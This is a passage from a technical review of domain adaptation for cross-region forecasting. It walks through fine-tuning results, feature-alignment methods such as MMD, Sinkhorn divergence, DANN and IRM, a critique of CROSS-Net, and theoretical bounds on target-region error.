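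Wang, Lin and colleagues tested only one amount of target data and warn against extending their results to others. Their data came from three Chinese cities, each recorded in a different year, and the Nanchang data cover only a week. CDPG is also still partly exposed to the problem of matching on noisy data, because it picks each station's traffic pattern from three days of data. The pattern seems to matter less than the description of the place. Leaving out the pattern raised the fine-tuned error in Shanghai to 0.185, and leaving out the image and text that describe the place raised it to 0.189.

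### How much does adaptation gain?

Comparing a forecaster's error before and after adaptation shows what the target labels contributed beyond the source data. Du (2025), in *City-Conditioned Memory for Multi-City Traffic and Mobility Forecasting*, reports both errors for traffic speeds in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Du compared an ordinary transformer (a widely used type of neural network) with one that had an extra component, CityMem, which stores traffic patterns and blends them according to the current traffic and a learned code for the city.

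| Test | Labelled target data | Error measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, Los Angeles to Bay Area | "a small labeled set" | Mean squared | 566.0 | 214.7 |
| The same with CityMem | "a small labeled set" | Mean squared | 150.3 | 55.0 |
| Transformer, Bay Area to Los Angeles | "a small labeled set" | Mean squared | 299.9 | 209.2 |
| The same with CityMem | "a small labeled set" | Mean squared | 396.8 | 186.9 |
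| UrbanPulse, Los Angeles to San Francisco, upper layers only | About two sevenths of one month's records | Mean squared, × 100 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CDPG, Shanghai | Three days | Mean absolute | 0.195 | 0.179 |
| CDPG, Nanjing | Three days | Mean absolute | 0.212 | 0.193 |
| CDPG, Nanchang | Three days | Mean absolute | 0.188 | 0.170 |

The gains range from 6% to 63%, and the largest come from models that performed badly before fine-tuning. Squared errors of 566 and 215 correspond to typical errors of about 24 and 15 in units of speed. Some of that error may come from predictions that are consistently too high or too low, which a few labels can correct. CDPG had less to gain because its parameters already suited each station.

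Du does not give the size of the labelled set, so the fall from 566 to 215 does not show how many labels another city would need. From Los Angeles to the Bay Area, adaptation cut both models' errors by a little over 60%, and CityMem was more accurate both before and after. In the other direction, CityMem was less accurate than the other model until adaptation, when it became the more accurate of the two. A model's accuracy before fine-tuning therefore may not show which model will be more accurate afterwards.

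Whether tuning improves a model can depend on the error measure. When Yang and Schläpfer moved a model from Fresno to Los Angeles, a much larger city, tuning the upper layers cut the mean squared error from 3.07 to 1.87 but raised the mean absolute error from 1.43 to 1.79. One possible reason is that most flows between pairs of places are tiny, so a model that forecasts almost no movement would make small errors on most pairs and large errors on the busy routes.

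### When source data do harm

Negative transfer occurs when source data make the target forecast worse. Showing it requires training the same network both with the source data and on target data alone. Wang, Geng and colleagues made this comparison using a single day of New York bike counts. A network called DeepST had an error of 0.350 when trained on that day alone, and 0.363 when first trained on two years of Washington data. The error of a second network, ST-ResNet, rose from 0.376 to 0.385. Fine-tuning helped both networks considerably between Washington and Chicago, which are closer in population than Washington and New York.

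RegionTrans reached 0.328 in New York. Wang, Geng and colleagues conclude that it avoids negative transfer because even dissimilar cities contain similar areas, such as business districts. This explanation is plausible, but they do not report how RegionTrans's own network performs when trained on New York alone, so we cannot tell whether the source data helped or harmed its performance.

The methods guard against negative transfer at different points. CrossTReS gives less weight to source areas that do not help. SCOT limits how much any one district can contribute to the matching. *Bridge* multiplies the retrieved demand by a factor that starts at zero, so retrieval has no influence until training changes the factor to lower the error. UrbanPulse's frozen layers address the opposite danger by limiting how much a small target sample can damage a good source model.

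Of these methods, only CrossTReS checks the source data against target labels. In the cross-city version of *Bridge*, the factor grows if retrieval helps in the source city, then stays fixed in the target city, where the retrieved patterns may be wrong. SCOT's limits keep the matching balanced, but a balanced match would still mislead if the matched districts follow different rules. Adding Chengdu to Beijing as a second source slightly raised SCOT's error for economic output in Xi'an, from 154.9 to 156.9. This increase may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the single-source version varied by about 3.5, and it could be detected only with Xi'an's own figures.

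The most direct safeguard is to hold back some target labels and use them to compare the adapted model with the unadapted model and one trained only on target data. A theorem bounds the number of labels needed to choose between models this way. Holding labels back leaves fewer of an already small supply for training. In the offset example, holding back nine of the eighteen labels doubles the correction's expected squared error from 2 to 4.

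## How does a model learn features that do not depend on the region?

Without labels from a region, researchers cannot measure a source model's error there or correct it. The alternative is to build features that need no correction. Researchers pursue two aims, which can conflict. One is to remove information about which region the data came from. The other is to keep features whose values lead to the same outcomes in every region, even if those features reveal the region.

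A method that removes traces of the region and a method that looks for shared rules can treat the same feature differently. One example is the trip count from the last half-hour. If city A averages 12 trips per cell and city B averages 3, a count of 12 strongly suggests that the data came from A, so the first method would weaken this feature. But if cells in both cities tend to repeat their last count, forecasting the last count works in both, and the second method would keep the feature.

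### Matching the features of two regions

The most direct way to remove traces of the region is to measure how far apart the features of two regions are and add that distance to the training objective:

objective = average forecast error on source labels + λ × distance between the regions' features

λ sets the weight on matching, and λ = 0 gives ordinary pooled training. The model computes features from inputs alone, so the matching can include unlabelled data from a target region.

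Comparing the average features of two regions is not enough, because the averages can agree while the spreads differ. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel k instead, a similarity score that is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are features drawn from region A, and b and b′ are features drawn from region B. If the two distributions are the same, the three averages are equal and the result is 0. With a suitable kernel, it is 0 only in that case.

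Suppose a feature equals 1 or 3 equally often in A and always equals 2 in B. Its average is 2 in both. With the kernel exp(−difference²/2), the average similarity is 0.568 within A, 1 within B and 0.607 between them, so MMD² is 0.568 + 1 − 2 × 0.607, or about 0.35. Training would then change the features to reduce MMD².

Long, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Transferable Features with Deep Adaptation Networks*, applied this penalty to image recognition, using labelled source images and unlabelled target images. They started with an eight-layer network already trained on a large image collection. They froze the first three layers, fine-tuned the next two, and applied the penalty to the last three, because features become more specific to the training data in later layers. They combined several kernels because a kernel suited to small differences may work poorly for large ones. With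 the kernel above, for example, MMD² is almost exactly 2 whether two features are 10 or 20 units apart, so training gets almost no signal about which way to move them.

### Matching source regions to each other

Matching can also work without any target data if the model has several source regions to compare. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *Feature-aligned N-BEATS with Sinkhorn Divergence*, added a matching step to N-BEATS, a forecasting network made of blocks grouped into stacks. Each block contributes part of the forecast, subtracts the part of the input it has accounted for, and passes the remainder to the next block.

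Their distance comes from optimal transport, which SCOT uses to match districts. For features x_i in one region and x_j in the other, with pairing strengths π_ij, the least total cost is

W(P, Q) = minimum over π of Σ π_ij × ‖x_i − x_j‖² + ε Σ π_ij × log( π_ij / (p_i q_j) )

where p_i and q_j are the shares of each feature in its own region. The part multiplied by ε makes the calculation much faster, but it also makes the cost of matching a distribution to itself differ from zero. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this bias:

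S(P, Q) = W(P, Q) − ½ W(P, P) − ½ W(Q, Q)

In the example with feature values 1 and 3 in region A and 2 in region B, every feature moves by 1 unit and S is about 1. Unlike the MMD with one narrow kernel, S keeps growing as the two regions' features move further apart.

The full training objective is

forecast error + λ × Σ over stacks of the largest S between any two source regions

Lee and colleagues first pass the features through a function that removes their scale. Otherwise the matching could mostly reduce differences in size rather than differences in trends and seasons. With three stacks and three sources, each training step needs nine distances. Computing them raised the time per step from 0.16 to 0.68 seconds for one version of the network. Exact optimal transport took 314 seconds.

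A bound on the error in the target region justifies the method. The target error is at most the sum of a weighted average of the source regions' errors, the distance from the target to the closest mixture of sources, the largest distance between two sources, and the difference between the source and target rules relating inputs to outputs. Without target data, training can reduce only the source errors and the distances between sources. If the target is far from every mixture of sources or follows a different rule, making the sources look alike does not remove that difference.

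The experiments also provide little evidence about geography, because their "domains" are types of series, not places. Four are financial (commodity prices, incomes, interest rates and exchange rates) and four are meteorological (pressure, rain, temperature and wind). Lee and colleagues trained on three types, forecast a fourth, and measured the symmetric percentage error, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. When all the sources were weather series and the target was financial, alignment cut the average error by 8% to 13%, depending on the version of the network. The error of the version called N-BEATS-G fell from 0.172 to 0.150. When the sources were financial and the target was a weather series, the same version's error fell only from 0.722 to 0.718. When source and target were both weather series, alignment slightly raised the error of another version, from 0.713 to 0.715.

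A plain linear model trained on weather series forecast incomes with a percentage error of 0.003, compared with 0.304 for aligned N-BEATS-G. But the linear model was thousands of times worse by a second measure, which divides the average miss by the typical change from one step to the next. Two measures of the same forecasts should not disagree that much, so the comparison with other models is hard to interpret. The comparison with and without alignment is safer because it uses the same network.

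Deng, Sprangers and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization in Time Series Forecasting*, also use source data only, but they even out the forecast errors. Their penalty adds up, over all pairs of source domains,

MMD between the two domains' features × difference between their average forecast errors

The penalty is therefore large when a model forecasts well in one domain and badly in a very different one. But it also disappears if the model becomes equally bad in both, for example if errors of 1 and 3 both become 3. The objective also includes the ordinary forecast error, which discourages this, and an extended version of the method puts less pressure on domains that are hard to forecast. Deng and colleagues assume that all domains share some underlying patterns and that none changes abruptly over time. They acknowledge that it is difficult to check how far real data meet these assumptions.

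### Training against a region classifier

A different way to measure whether features reveal the region is to train a classifier to guess it. If the best classifier does no better than chance, the features of the two regions are indistinguishable to it. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, built this test into the training of DANN, the method that the crop-mapping studies used. The network has three parts. A feature extractor turns inputs into features, a predictor turns the features into a forecast, and a region classifier guesses from the same features whether an example came from the source or the target. The objective is

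E = average prediction error on source labels − λ × average classification error on source and target inputs

Training changes the extractor and the predictor to lower E, and changes the classifier to raise E, which means making fewer classification errors. Each step goes as follows:

1. Compute features for some labelled source examples and some unlabelled target examples.
2. Adjust the predictor to reduce its error on the source labels.
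3. Adjust the classifier to guess the region more accurately.
4. Adjust the extractor so that the predictor does better and the classifier does worse.

Ganin and colleagues train the feature extractor and the region classifier in one pass, with a "gradient reversal layer" between them. The layer passes features to the classifier unchanged, but flips the sign of the correction that comes back. The correction that helps the classifier identify the region therefore pushes the extractor to produce features that make the region harder to identify.

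The classifier must be retrained continually. Suppose the features led it to label every example from region A as "B" and every example from region B as "A". It would always be wrong, even though the features identified the region perfectly. Retraining would correct this by swapping the labels, so the extractor can only keep the classifier wrong by removing the information it uses.

Ganin and colleagues illustrated the method with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The target data were the same crescents rotated by 35 degrees, with the labels removed. An ordinary network classified the source points correctly but misclassified some of the target points, while DANN classified every point in both sets correctly. Rotation is an easy case for the method because each target crescent still has an obvious counterpart in the source.

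Hydrologists and traffic researchers have adapted the idea to forecasting, but their methods need different data from the target region. *Attention-based Domain Adaptation Forecasting of Streamflow in Data-Sparse Regions* (Oruche and O'Donncha, 2023) trains a model to forecast river flow a day ahead while a classifier learns to tell a data-rich region from a data-poor one. *Domain Adversarial Spatial-Temporal Network* (Tang, 2022) presents DASTNet, which trains on several source road networks to learn features that don't reveal which city the data came from. DASTNet is still a supervised transfer method, because it then fine-tunes on traffic data from the target city.

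*A Simple Baseline for Adversarial Domain Adaptation-based Unsupervised Flood Forecasting* (2022) compares feature alignment with training on a small amount of labelled data. Its model, FloodDAN, is first trained to forecast floods in the Tunxi basin. A new rainfall encoder is then trained for the Changhua basin so that its features resemble Tunxi's. The forecasting part stays unchanged and also takes Changhua's recent river flow as input. FloodDAN had a mean squared error of 7,705 with no labelled training data from Changhua, compared with 12,038 for a model given 114 hours of labelled data. Those 114 hours, less than five days, seem to have been too little to learn from. The test does not show that alignment beats training on a larger sample or fine-tuning from a good starting point.

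The classifier can also work without target data, by predicting which of several source regions an example came from. This becomes awkward when there are very many regions. *HydroDCM* (2025), a method for forecasting reservoir inflow, treats every reservoir as its own region, so it uses the reservoirs' attributes instead of region names.

Some of the benefit of these penalties may come from restraining the network in general rather than from hiding the region. Quarenghi and Beucler (2026), in *Transferring knowledge across regions*, are testing alignment and adversarial training on a related task, turning coarse weather maps into detailed ones. In their preliminary results, even two general methods made performance more consistent between regions: dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the examples.

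### One best predictor for every region

Neither matching nor adversarial training checks what happens after a given feature value occurs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, make this the central requirement. Their method, IRM, looks for features Φ and a predictor w that minimise

Σ over source regions e of R_e(w ∘ Φ), the error in region e of applying w to the features,

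on the condition that, in every source region, no other predictor using the same features would have a lower error than w. For squared error this means that a given feature value has the same average outcome in every source region where it occurs. IRM needs labels from several source regions and no data from the target.

The condition is hard to enforce, because checking it means solving a separate training problem for each region. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use an approximation. They multiply all of a model's forecasts f by a number w, and ask whether moving w away from 1 would reduce the error in any single region:

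Σ over e of [ R_e(f) + λ × ( slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1 )² ]

If every cell always has 12 trips in one source city and 8 in another, pooled training with no useful inputs settles on a forecast of 10 for both. Scaling the forecast up would reduce the squared error in the first city, and scaling it down would reduce it in the second. The slopes of the error with respect to this scaling are −40 and +40, which cancel in the pooled error, so ordinary training stops there. The IRM penalty squares each slope before adding them, so each city contributes 1,600. If the model can use the last count as a feature, it forecasts 12 and 8 correctly and the penalty falls to zero. IRM therefore allows this feature even though it tells the cities apart perfectly.

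Arjovsky and colleagues explain which features IRM should discard with a small system of equations. An input X₁ causes the outcome Y, and a second input X₂ is a consequence of it:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

One training region has σ² = 10 and another has σ² = 20. A model that uses both inputs gives X₁ and X₂ weights of 0.09 and 0.91 in the first region, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. A model that uses only X₁ gives it a weight of 1 in both. Only the rule based on X₁ is the same everywhere, and it would still hold in a region where X₂ was no longer related to Y. Matching feature distributions would fail in this example because the variance of X₁ differs between the regions, which makes X₁ appear to depend on the region.

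Dropping X₂ raises the mean squared error in the two training regions, though, from 0.91 and 0.95 with both inputs to 10 and 20 with X₁ alone. This makes sense only if the link between X₂ and the outcome might not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues assume that it might not, because they judge a model by its worst error over every possible change to the inputs.

A forecaster's inputs come before the outcome, so they can't be consequences of it, but some behave as if they were. For example, the number of taxis waiting outside a station may predict trips very well in a city where dispatchers send cars to meet the trains, but it would be a poor predictor in a city where drivers just park there.

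Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can detect a feature whose effect depends on the region only if that effect differs among the source regions. If rain adds 3 trips in one source city and removes 1 in another, the penalty discourages the model from using rain in the same way for both. If rain adds 3 trips in every source city, IRM keeps it, and the forecasts will be wrong in a target city where rain has the opposite effect. Researchers continue to rework the method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), for example, starts from IRM's two-level optimisation problem.

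The methods so far differ in what they ask of the target region during training:

| Method | How it seeks region-independent features | Target data used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Reduces the MMD between source and target features | Unlabelled inputs |
| Ganin and colleagues (DANN) | Trains against a source-or-target classifier | Unlabelled inputs |
| FloodDAN | Trains a target encoder to imitate source features | Unlabelled inputs |
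| Tang (DASTNet) | Trains against a classifier, then fine-tunes | Labelled traffic data |
| Lee and colleagues | Reduces the Sinkhorn divergence between sources | None |
| Deng and colleagues | Evens out errors between dissimilar sources | None |
| Arjovsky and colleagues (IRM) | Requires one best predictor for all sources | None |

### CROSS-Net: three maps and two encoders

CROSS-Net (Ozeki et al., first posted in 2023 and since revised) also trains only on source regions. It combines a region classifier with disentanglement, which *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (2025) lists as an alternative to alignment. A disentangling model separates region-specific features from shared ones and forecasts from the shared ones, rather than forcing all its features to look alike across regions.

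The model first describes a city by three graphs. In each, the nodes are hexagonal map cells with sides of 1.4 km.

- **The demand graph** holds the trip counts for the last six half-hours. It connects each cell to its six neighbours and records both the straight-line distance and the distance by road.
- **The mobility graph** holds long-run travel habits. It connects each cell to at most five others, the most common destinations of trips that start there.
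- **The semantic graph** describes what each cell contains, such as homes, offices, shops or entertainment, according to data from Foursquare, a provider of location data.

Graph networks summarise each view by passing information between connected cells, and CROSS-Net joins the three summaries into one set of inputs, x. It gives each cell's position relative to the city centre rather than as latitude and longitude, which would identify the city.

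Two encoders with the same structure then take x as input. One produces features z, which are meant to be region-agnostic, and the other produces region-specific features z_r. A decoder is meant to reconstruct the inputs from z and z_r together. A demand predictor uses features to predict trip counts, and a region classifier uses them to predict the region. After training, the forecast depends only on z and the demand predictor.

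### The three losses, and two problems with them

Three losses are meant to sort the information between z and z_r. The reconstruction loss is

L_elbo = average log p(x | z, z_r) − KL(z_r) − KL(z)

Its first part is high when the decoder can rebuild the inputs, so that z and z_r together retain what was in x. The KL parts measure how far each set of features strays from a standard bell curve. The task loss gives each encoder its own job:

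L_TS = average of [ error in forecasting demand from z + error in guessing the region from z_r ]

The "independent excitation" loss is meant to make each encoder bad at the other's job:

L_IE = − average of [ error in forecasting demand from z_r + error in guessing the region from z ]

Ozeki and colleagues train the model to minimise the loss L = L_elbo + α L_TS + β L_IE, with α = 10 and β = 1.

The printed formula for L has the wrong sign on the reconstruction loss and should use −L_elbo. L_elbo is higher when reconstruction is better, so minimising it would train the decoder to rebuild the inputs badly and push the features away from the bell curve. This is probably a notation error, since a model trained on the printed formula would be unlikely to work.

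The problem with L_IE is more serious, because a negated error has no lower limit. If the demand predictor forecasts 1,000 trips from z_r where 3 took place, the loss falls by 997, and a larger forecast would lower it further. Training could therefore reduce L indefinitely by making useless forecasts from z_r even worse, without improving the forecasts that matter. A small β, early stopping or a cap on the error would limit the damage, but the formula contains no cap.

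The same flaw affects the region classifier. With two training cities, a classifier that has no information about the city gives each a probability of 50%, for a log loss of 0.69. One that gives the true city a probability of only 1% has a log loss of 4.6, so L_IE favours a confidently wrong classifier over an uninformed one. But a classifier can be wrong that reliably only if z reveals the city, since swapping its two answers would give the right city nearly every time.

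DANN avoids this because it keeps training the classifier on the features that are meant to hide the region. Ozeki and colleagues call their approach partly adversarial, but they give one combined loss and no separate step in which the classifier learns to read z. They acknowledge a related limitation, that no explicit constraint keeps z and z_r independent.

### How much do the region-agnostic features still reveal?

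To check the separation, Ozeki and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to identify the region from the finished features. Its accuracy was 81% with z_r and 52% with z on the American data, and 79% and 49% on the Japanese data. The encoders had therefore moved some regional information out of z.

How much regional information remains in z depends on how accurate guessing would be, which Ozeki and colleagues do not report. With equal numbers of examples from each region, guessing would be right 33% of the time for three American cities and 20% for five Japanese regions, so the probe's accuracies of 52% and 49% would mean that z still contains a good deal of information about the region. If the probe had to distinguish only the two American cities used for training, 52% would be close to chance. In Japan, one region supplied fourteen months of data and the others about five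 each. If each half-hour counts as one example, always naming that region would be right about 43% of the time, not far below the probe's 49%. The linear probe also gives only a lower limit on the regional information in z, since a more flexible classifier might find more.

The results of other checks looked similarly good. The correlation between z and z_r was 0.05 in the American data and 0.12 in the Japanese data, and their overall structures were almost entirely different. These results show that z and z_r differ, but z could still contain regional information, because two unrelated sets of features can each identify the region.

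Some leakage of regional information into z may be unavoidable. Ozeki and colleagues include the absolute level of demand among the region-dependent characteristics that the model should suppress, yet the model has to forecast absolute trip counts from z. If one city averages 12 trips per cell and another averages 3, good forecasts from z would reveal which city the data came from.

### The results

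Ozeki and colleagues tested CROSS-Net on two collections of data. Twenty taxi companies supplied the first, which has about 110,000 trips from five Japanese regions, recorded between October 2021 and April 2023. The second is public and covers about a month each from San Francisco in 2008 (850,000 records), New York in 2019 (100,000) and Chicago in 2022 (308,000). For each test on an unseen region, they trained the model on the other regions in the same collection. Accuracy is again the share of forecasts that miss by less than two.

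CROSS-Net was 80.2% accurate in unseen regions. The strongest competing methods, including the adversarial method Ada-STGCN, were at least 3.5% behind, and the weakest was 28.6% behind. CROSS-Net also outperformed ST-DAN, which reduces the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between cities.

This result does not fit well with the separate tests on random splits, unseen regions and later periods. Ozeki and colleagues say that CROSS-Net reached at least 80.2% in unseen regions on both collections, but in those tests it reached only 79.8% in unseen American cities and 76.9% in unseen Japanese regions. They also report that a model trained and tested within one region was less than 1% more accurate than CROSS-Net in an unseen region. In the separate tests, accuracy fell by 5.7 points in the United States and 3.0 in Japan between a random split and an unseen region. The comparisons are not identical,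 since a random split can draw training data from every region, but the gap needs explaining.

The American results are odd in another way. A model tested on San Francisco learned from data recorded in other cities at least ten years later, yet forecasting an unseen city was easier than forecasting a later part of the same month or so. Perhaps those later parts happened to contain more busy cells, where it is harder to keep the error below two.

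The comparison with other methods does not isolate the effect of the region-agnostic features, because the methods received different inputs. CROSS-Net used three graphs, while the basic graph network received only the semantic graph and ST-DAN used a single view of the data. CROSS-Net loses much of its accuracy without recent demand, so a method without that input starts at a disadvantage. A fairer test would give every method the same three graphs and include CROSS-Net's own network trained on pooled data without the losses that separate z from z_r.

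CROSS-Net needs the target region's demand for the last six half-hours, which also limits the claim that it works in any region. A company that has not yet opened in a city has no such counts of its own. GenCast, by Su and colleagues, instead uses live data from neighbouring areas. It lowered forecast errors by up to 3.1% compared with the best competing method, but it needs monitored roads nearby, which a separate city may not have.

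### How hard is it to miss by less than two?

The accuracy measure is very generous where demand is low. Region r3 in Japan recorded 6,900 trips over 140 days. CROSS-Net counts both the pick-up and the drop-off as demand, which makes 13,800 events. The region measures 14.4 by 14.4 km, enough for about 41 hexagons of 5.1 km² each, and 140 days contain 6,720 half-hour slots. Average demand is therefore

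13,800 / (41 × 6,720) ≈ 0.05 events per cell and slot

In r3, always forecasting zero would be wrong only where two or more events fell in the same cell and slot. With 13,800 events, that can happen in at most 6,900 of about 275,000 cases, or 2.5%, so the forecast would be at least 97% accurate.

The same calculation gives between 0.02 and 0.08 events per cell and slot in the other four Japanese regions, where a forecast of zero would be at least 95% accurate. CROSS-Net did best in r4, which Ozeki and colleagues attribute to its even demand and few outside influences. By this calculation, r4 also has the fewest events per cell and slot of the five regions, which may be the simpler explanation. In New York the average is about 0.4, and a forecast of zero would be at least 79% accurate, which is roughly CROSS-Net's reported accuracy for American cities as a whole. Chicago and San Francisco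 were busier, so a forecast of zero would be less accurate there.

All this assumes that the grid covers each region's whole rectangle and that the test includes empty slots. Ozeki and colleagues do not say whether they removed the empty slots. If they kept them, CROSS-Net's 76.9% accuracy in Japan was far below what always forecasting zero would have scored. If they removed them, the accuracy describes only the places and times where somebody took a taxi, which a company cannot know in advance. Comparing the model's mean absolute error over all cells with the errors from forecasting zero and from repeating the last count would show whether it had learned anything useful about a new city.

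## Why can region-independent features fail even when they are learned perfectly?

Methods such as DANN and CROSS-Net aim to learn features that have the same distribution in every region and to forecast the source regions accurately. Even if training achieves both aims perfectly, the model's forecasts for a new region can still be wrong every time. According to a theorem that motivated much of this research, the error in the new region is at most the sum of three terms. Feature matching reduces two of them but can increase the third.

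### The term that needs target labels

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a map cell will be busy in the next half-hour. The error is the share of wrong forecasts, and for any model h

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + J

D measures how differently the inputs are distributed in the two regions. Two models of the kind under consideration may disagree more often in one region than in the other, and D is the largest such difference in disagreement rate for any pair. J, the best joint error, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that kind can reach.

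The proof takes three steps. Let h* be the model that reaches J.

1. In the target region, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two models disagree.
2. They disagree at most D more often in the target region than in the source region.
3. In the source region, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

Adding these up gives the source error of h, plus D, plus the two errors of h*, which sum to J.

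Source labels are enough to estimate the first term. Unlabelled data from both regions are enough to estimate D with a region classifier like DANN's. The more mistakes the classifier makes, the smaller D is. But J includes an error in the target region, which nobody can measure without target labels. According to *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020), researchers often assume that J is tiny and work on the other two terms.

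That assumption matters a great deal. J is the lowest possible sum of the source and target errors, so a model with no source error has a target error of at least J. If the features also match perfectly, D is 0 and, by the theorem, the target error is at most J. The target error is then exactly J, the only term not measured during training.

J also depends on the features, because a model can only use the information they retain. J may therefore be low for the raw inputs but high for the features. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* cites an earlier finding that J was much higher with DANN's features than with those of ResNet-50, a standard image network used without alignment.

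The theorem shows what matters but is a poor guide to the size of the error. When D has to be estimated from a limited sample, Ben-David and colleagues add a fourth term to the bound. With 10,000 unlabelled examples from each region and a very simple kind of model, whose VC dimension (a measure of flexibility) is 10, this term alone is about 0.57 at 95% confidence, which is higher than the 0.5 error from tossing a coin.

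### Perfect matching with every forecast wrong

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one input variable in which matching the features across the source and target domains raises J, the lowest sum of errors on the two domains that any single predictor can achieve, from 0 to 1.

| | Source region | Target region |
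|---|---|---|
| Inputs | x spread evenly from −1 to 0 | x spread evenly from 1 to 2 |
| The outcome is 1 when | x is above −0.5 | x is below 1.5 |
| Feature z | x + 1 | x − 1 |
| In terms of z, the outcome is 1 when | z is above 0.5 | z is below 0.5 |

Before matching, forecasting 1 when x is between −0.5 and 1.5, and 0 otherwise, is correct in both regions, so J is 0. After matching, the feature z is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both regions, so no classifier can tell them apart and D is 0. But a z of 0.75 stands for x = −0.25 in the source region, where the outcome is 1, and for x = 1.75 in the target region, where it is 0. Any forecast for this value of z, or for any other, is right in one region and wrong in the other. The two errors therefore always sum to 1, and a model that is perfect in the source region is wrong about every example in the target region.

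The feature would have worked if z were 2 − x in the target region. It would still be spread evenly from 0 to 1, but high values would mean an outcome of 1 in both regions, and J would stay at 0. Both versions of z give the same source error and the same D, so the training objective has the same value for both, but a single target label would be enough to tell them apart.

The example also shows that covariate shift in the inputs does not guarantee covariate shift in the features. Every value of z leads to two different outcomes, even though no value of x does. Luo and Ren (2024), in *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift*, note that converting inputs into features does not necessarily preserve a shared rule. It does preserve the rule if different inputs always get different feature values. But where the inputs of two regions do not overlap, as here, matching the features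 means giving inputs from one region the same feature values as inputs from the other. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026) similarly warns that, in forecasting, aligning series that follow different dynamics may pair patterns that do not correspond.

Zhao and colleagues also trained DANN to recognise digits across three image collections in which the ten digits occur in different proportions. In the four transfers they show, target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept improving. They expected this from the theory, although ordinary overfitting to the source images could produce a similar pattern.

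### Forecasting 12 trips where 3 take place

For trip counts, the failure follows from the two cities' averages. City A again averages 12 trips per cell per half-hour, and city B averages 3. Suppose the features have the same distribution in both cities.

1. The model computes its forecasts from the features alone, so the forecasts also have the same distribution in both cities, and therefore the same average.
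2. If the model is unbiased in A, its forecasts average 12 there, so they average 12 in B too.
3. Trips in B average 3, so the forecasts for B are 9 too high on average.
4. The mean absolute error is at least as large as the average error, because misses in opposite directions cancel in the average error but not in the mean absolute error. It is therefore at least 9 trips.

Forecasting zero trips in B would give a mean absolute error of 3. The model with perfectly matched features has an error at least three times as large.

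The model could also spread the error over both cities. If its forecasts average m in both cities, the mean absolute error is at least |m − 12| in A and |m − 3| in B. These errors sum to at least 9, the gap between 12 and 3. If m is 7.5, the error is at least 4.5 in each city. Zhao (2021), in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*, proved this result for numerical forecasts in general. The paper is about fairness, so its two groups are demographic, but the same mathematics applies to cities. For squared errors, the sum is at least half the square of the gap, or 40.5 here.

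The problem can remain even when two cities have the same average. Zhao's general theorem replaces the gap in averages with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that outcomes would have to move to turn one city's distribution into the other's. If every cell in one city has 3 trips, while half the cells in another have 0 and the other half have 6, both cities average 3. The Wasserstein distance between their distributions is also 3 trips, so the mean absolute errors in the two cities sum to at least 3.

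Perfect matching would require the model to discard the last trip count even if that count alone were enough to forecast perfectly in both cities, so this failure does not come from a lack of information.

Real methods match features only approximately, which lowers the minimum error. Chi, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression*, proved that

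squared error in A + squared error in B ≥ ½ × (distance between outcomes − distance between forecasts)²

whenever the first distance is the larger one. If the outcomes in the two cities are 9 trips apart and the forecasts are 6 apart, the squared errors sum to at least 4.5, compared with 40.5 under perfect matching. The weight that a training objective gives to alignment can therefore make a great difference to the target error.

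Whether the error shows up in training depends on which cities have labels. If A and B are both source regions, a model that predicts an average of 7.5 trips in each makes large errors on its own training labels, so the forecast loss counteracts the matching loss. If B is the target region, no term in the training objective reflects the 9-trip error.

The argument also assumes that the forecast depends only on the matched features. A model like TopoST, which restores each location's recent level at the end, could match its features perfectly and still forecast an average of 12 trips in A and 3 in B, though it would need recent counts from B to do so.

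### Lower bounds under label shift

For yes-or-no outcomes, Zhao and colleagues proved a lower bound that also covers imperfect matching:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d_Y − d_Z)²

The bound applies when d_Y, the distance between the two regions' outcome distributions, is at least as large as d_Z, the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Under label shift d_Y is above 0, so making the feature distributions more similar raises the minimum error.

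Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always tight. Suppose 80% of half-hour slots are busy in A and 20% in B. Then d_Y is about 0.53, and with perfect matching the bound gives a minimum of 0.14 for the sum of the two errors. The argument from averages gives a much higher minimum. Because the model forecasts "busy" equally often in both cities, its errors sum to at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Matching can even fail completely without any label shift. In Zhao and colleagues' example with one input, half of the outcomes are 1 in both regions, so the bound is 0, but the errors sum to 1.

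In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues extended the bound to any number of classes and to a variant of DANN whose region classifier takes the model's predictions as input along with the features. They call methods that match features and minimise source error "fundamentally flawed" under label shift. The bound describes the full distributions rather than a sample, so more data would not help.

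Their solution is to match features separately for each outcome, so that busy slots in A resemble busy slots in B and quiet slots resemble quiet ones, while the proportions can differ. They call this condition generalised label shift. Matching this way directly would require knowing which slots in B are busy, but the method only estimates how many are. Suppose a model trained in A labels 90% of busy slots there as busy, and wrongly labels 20% of quiet slots as busy. If it labels 34% of the slots in B as busy, the true share p satisfies

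0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.34

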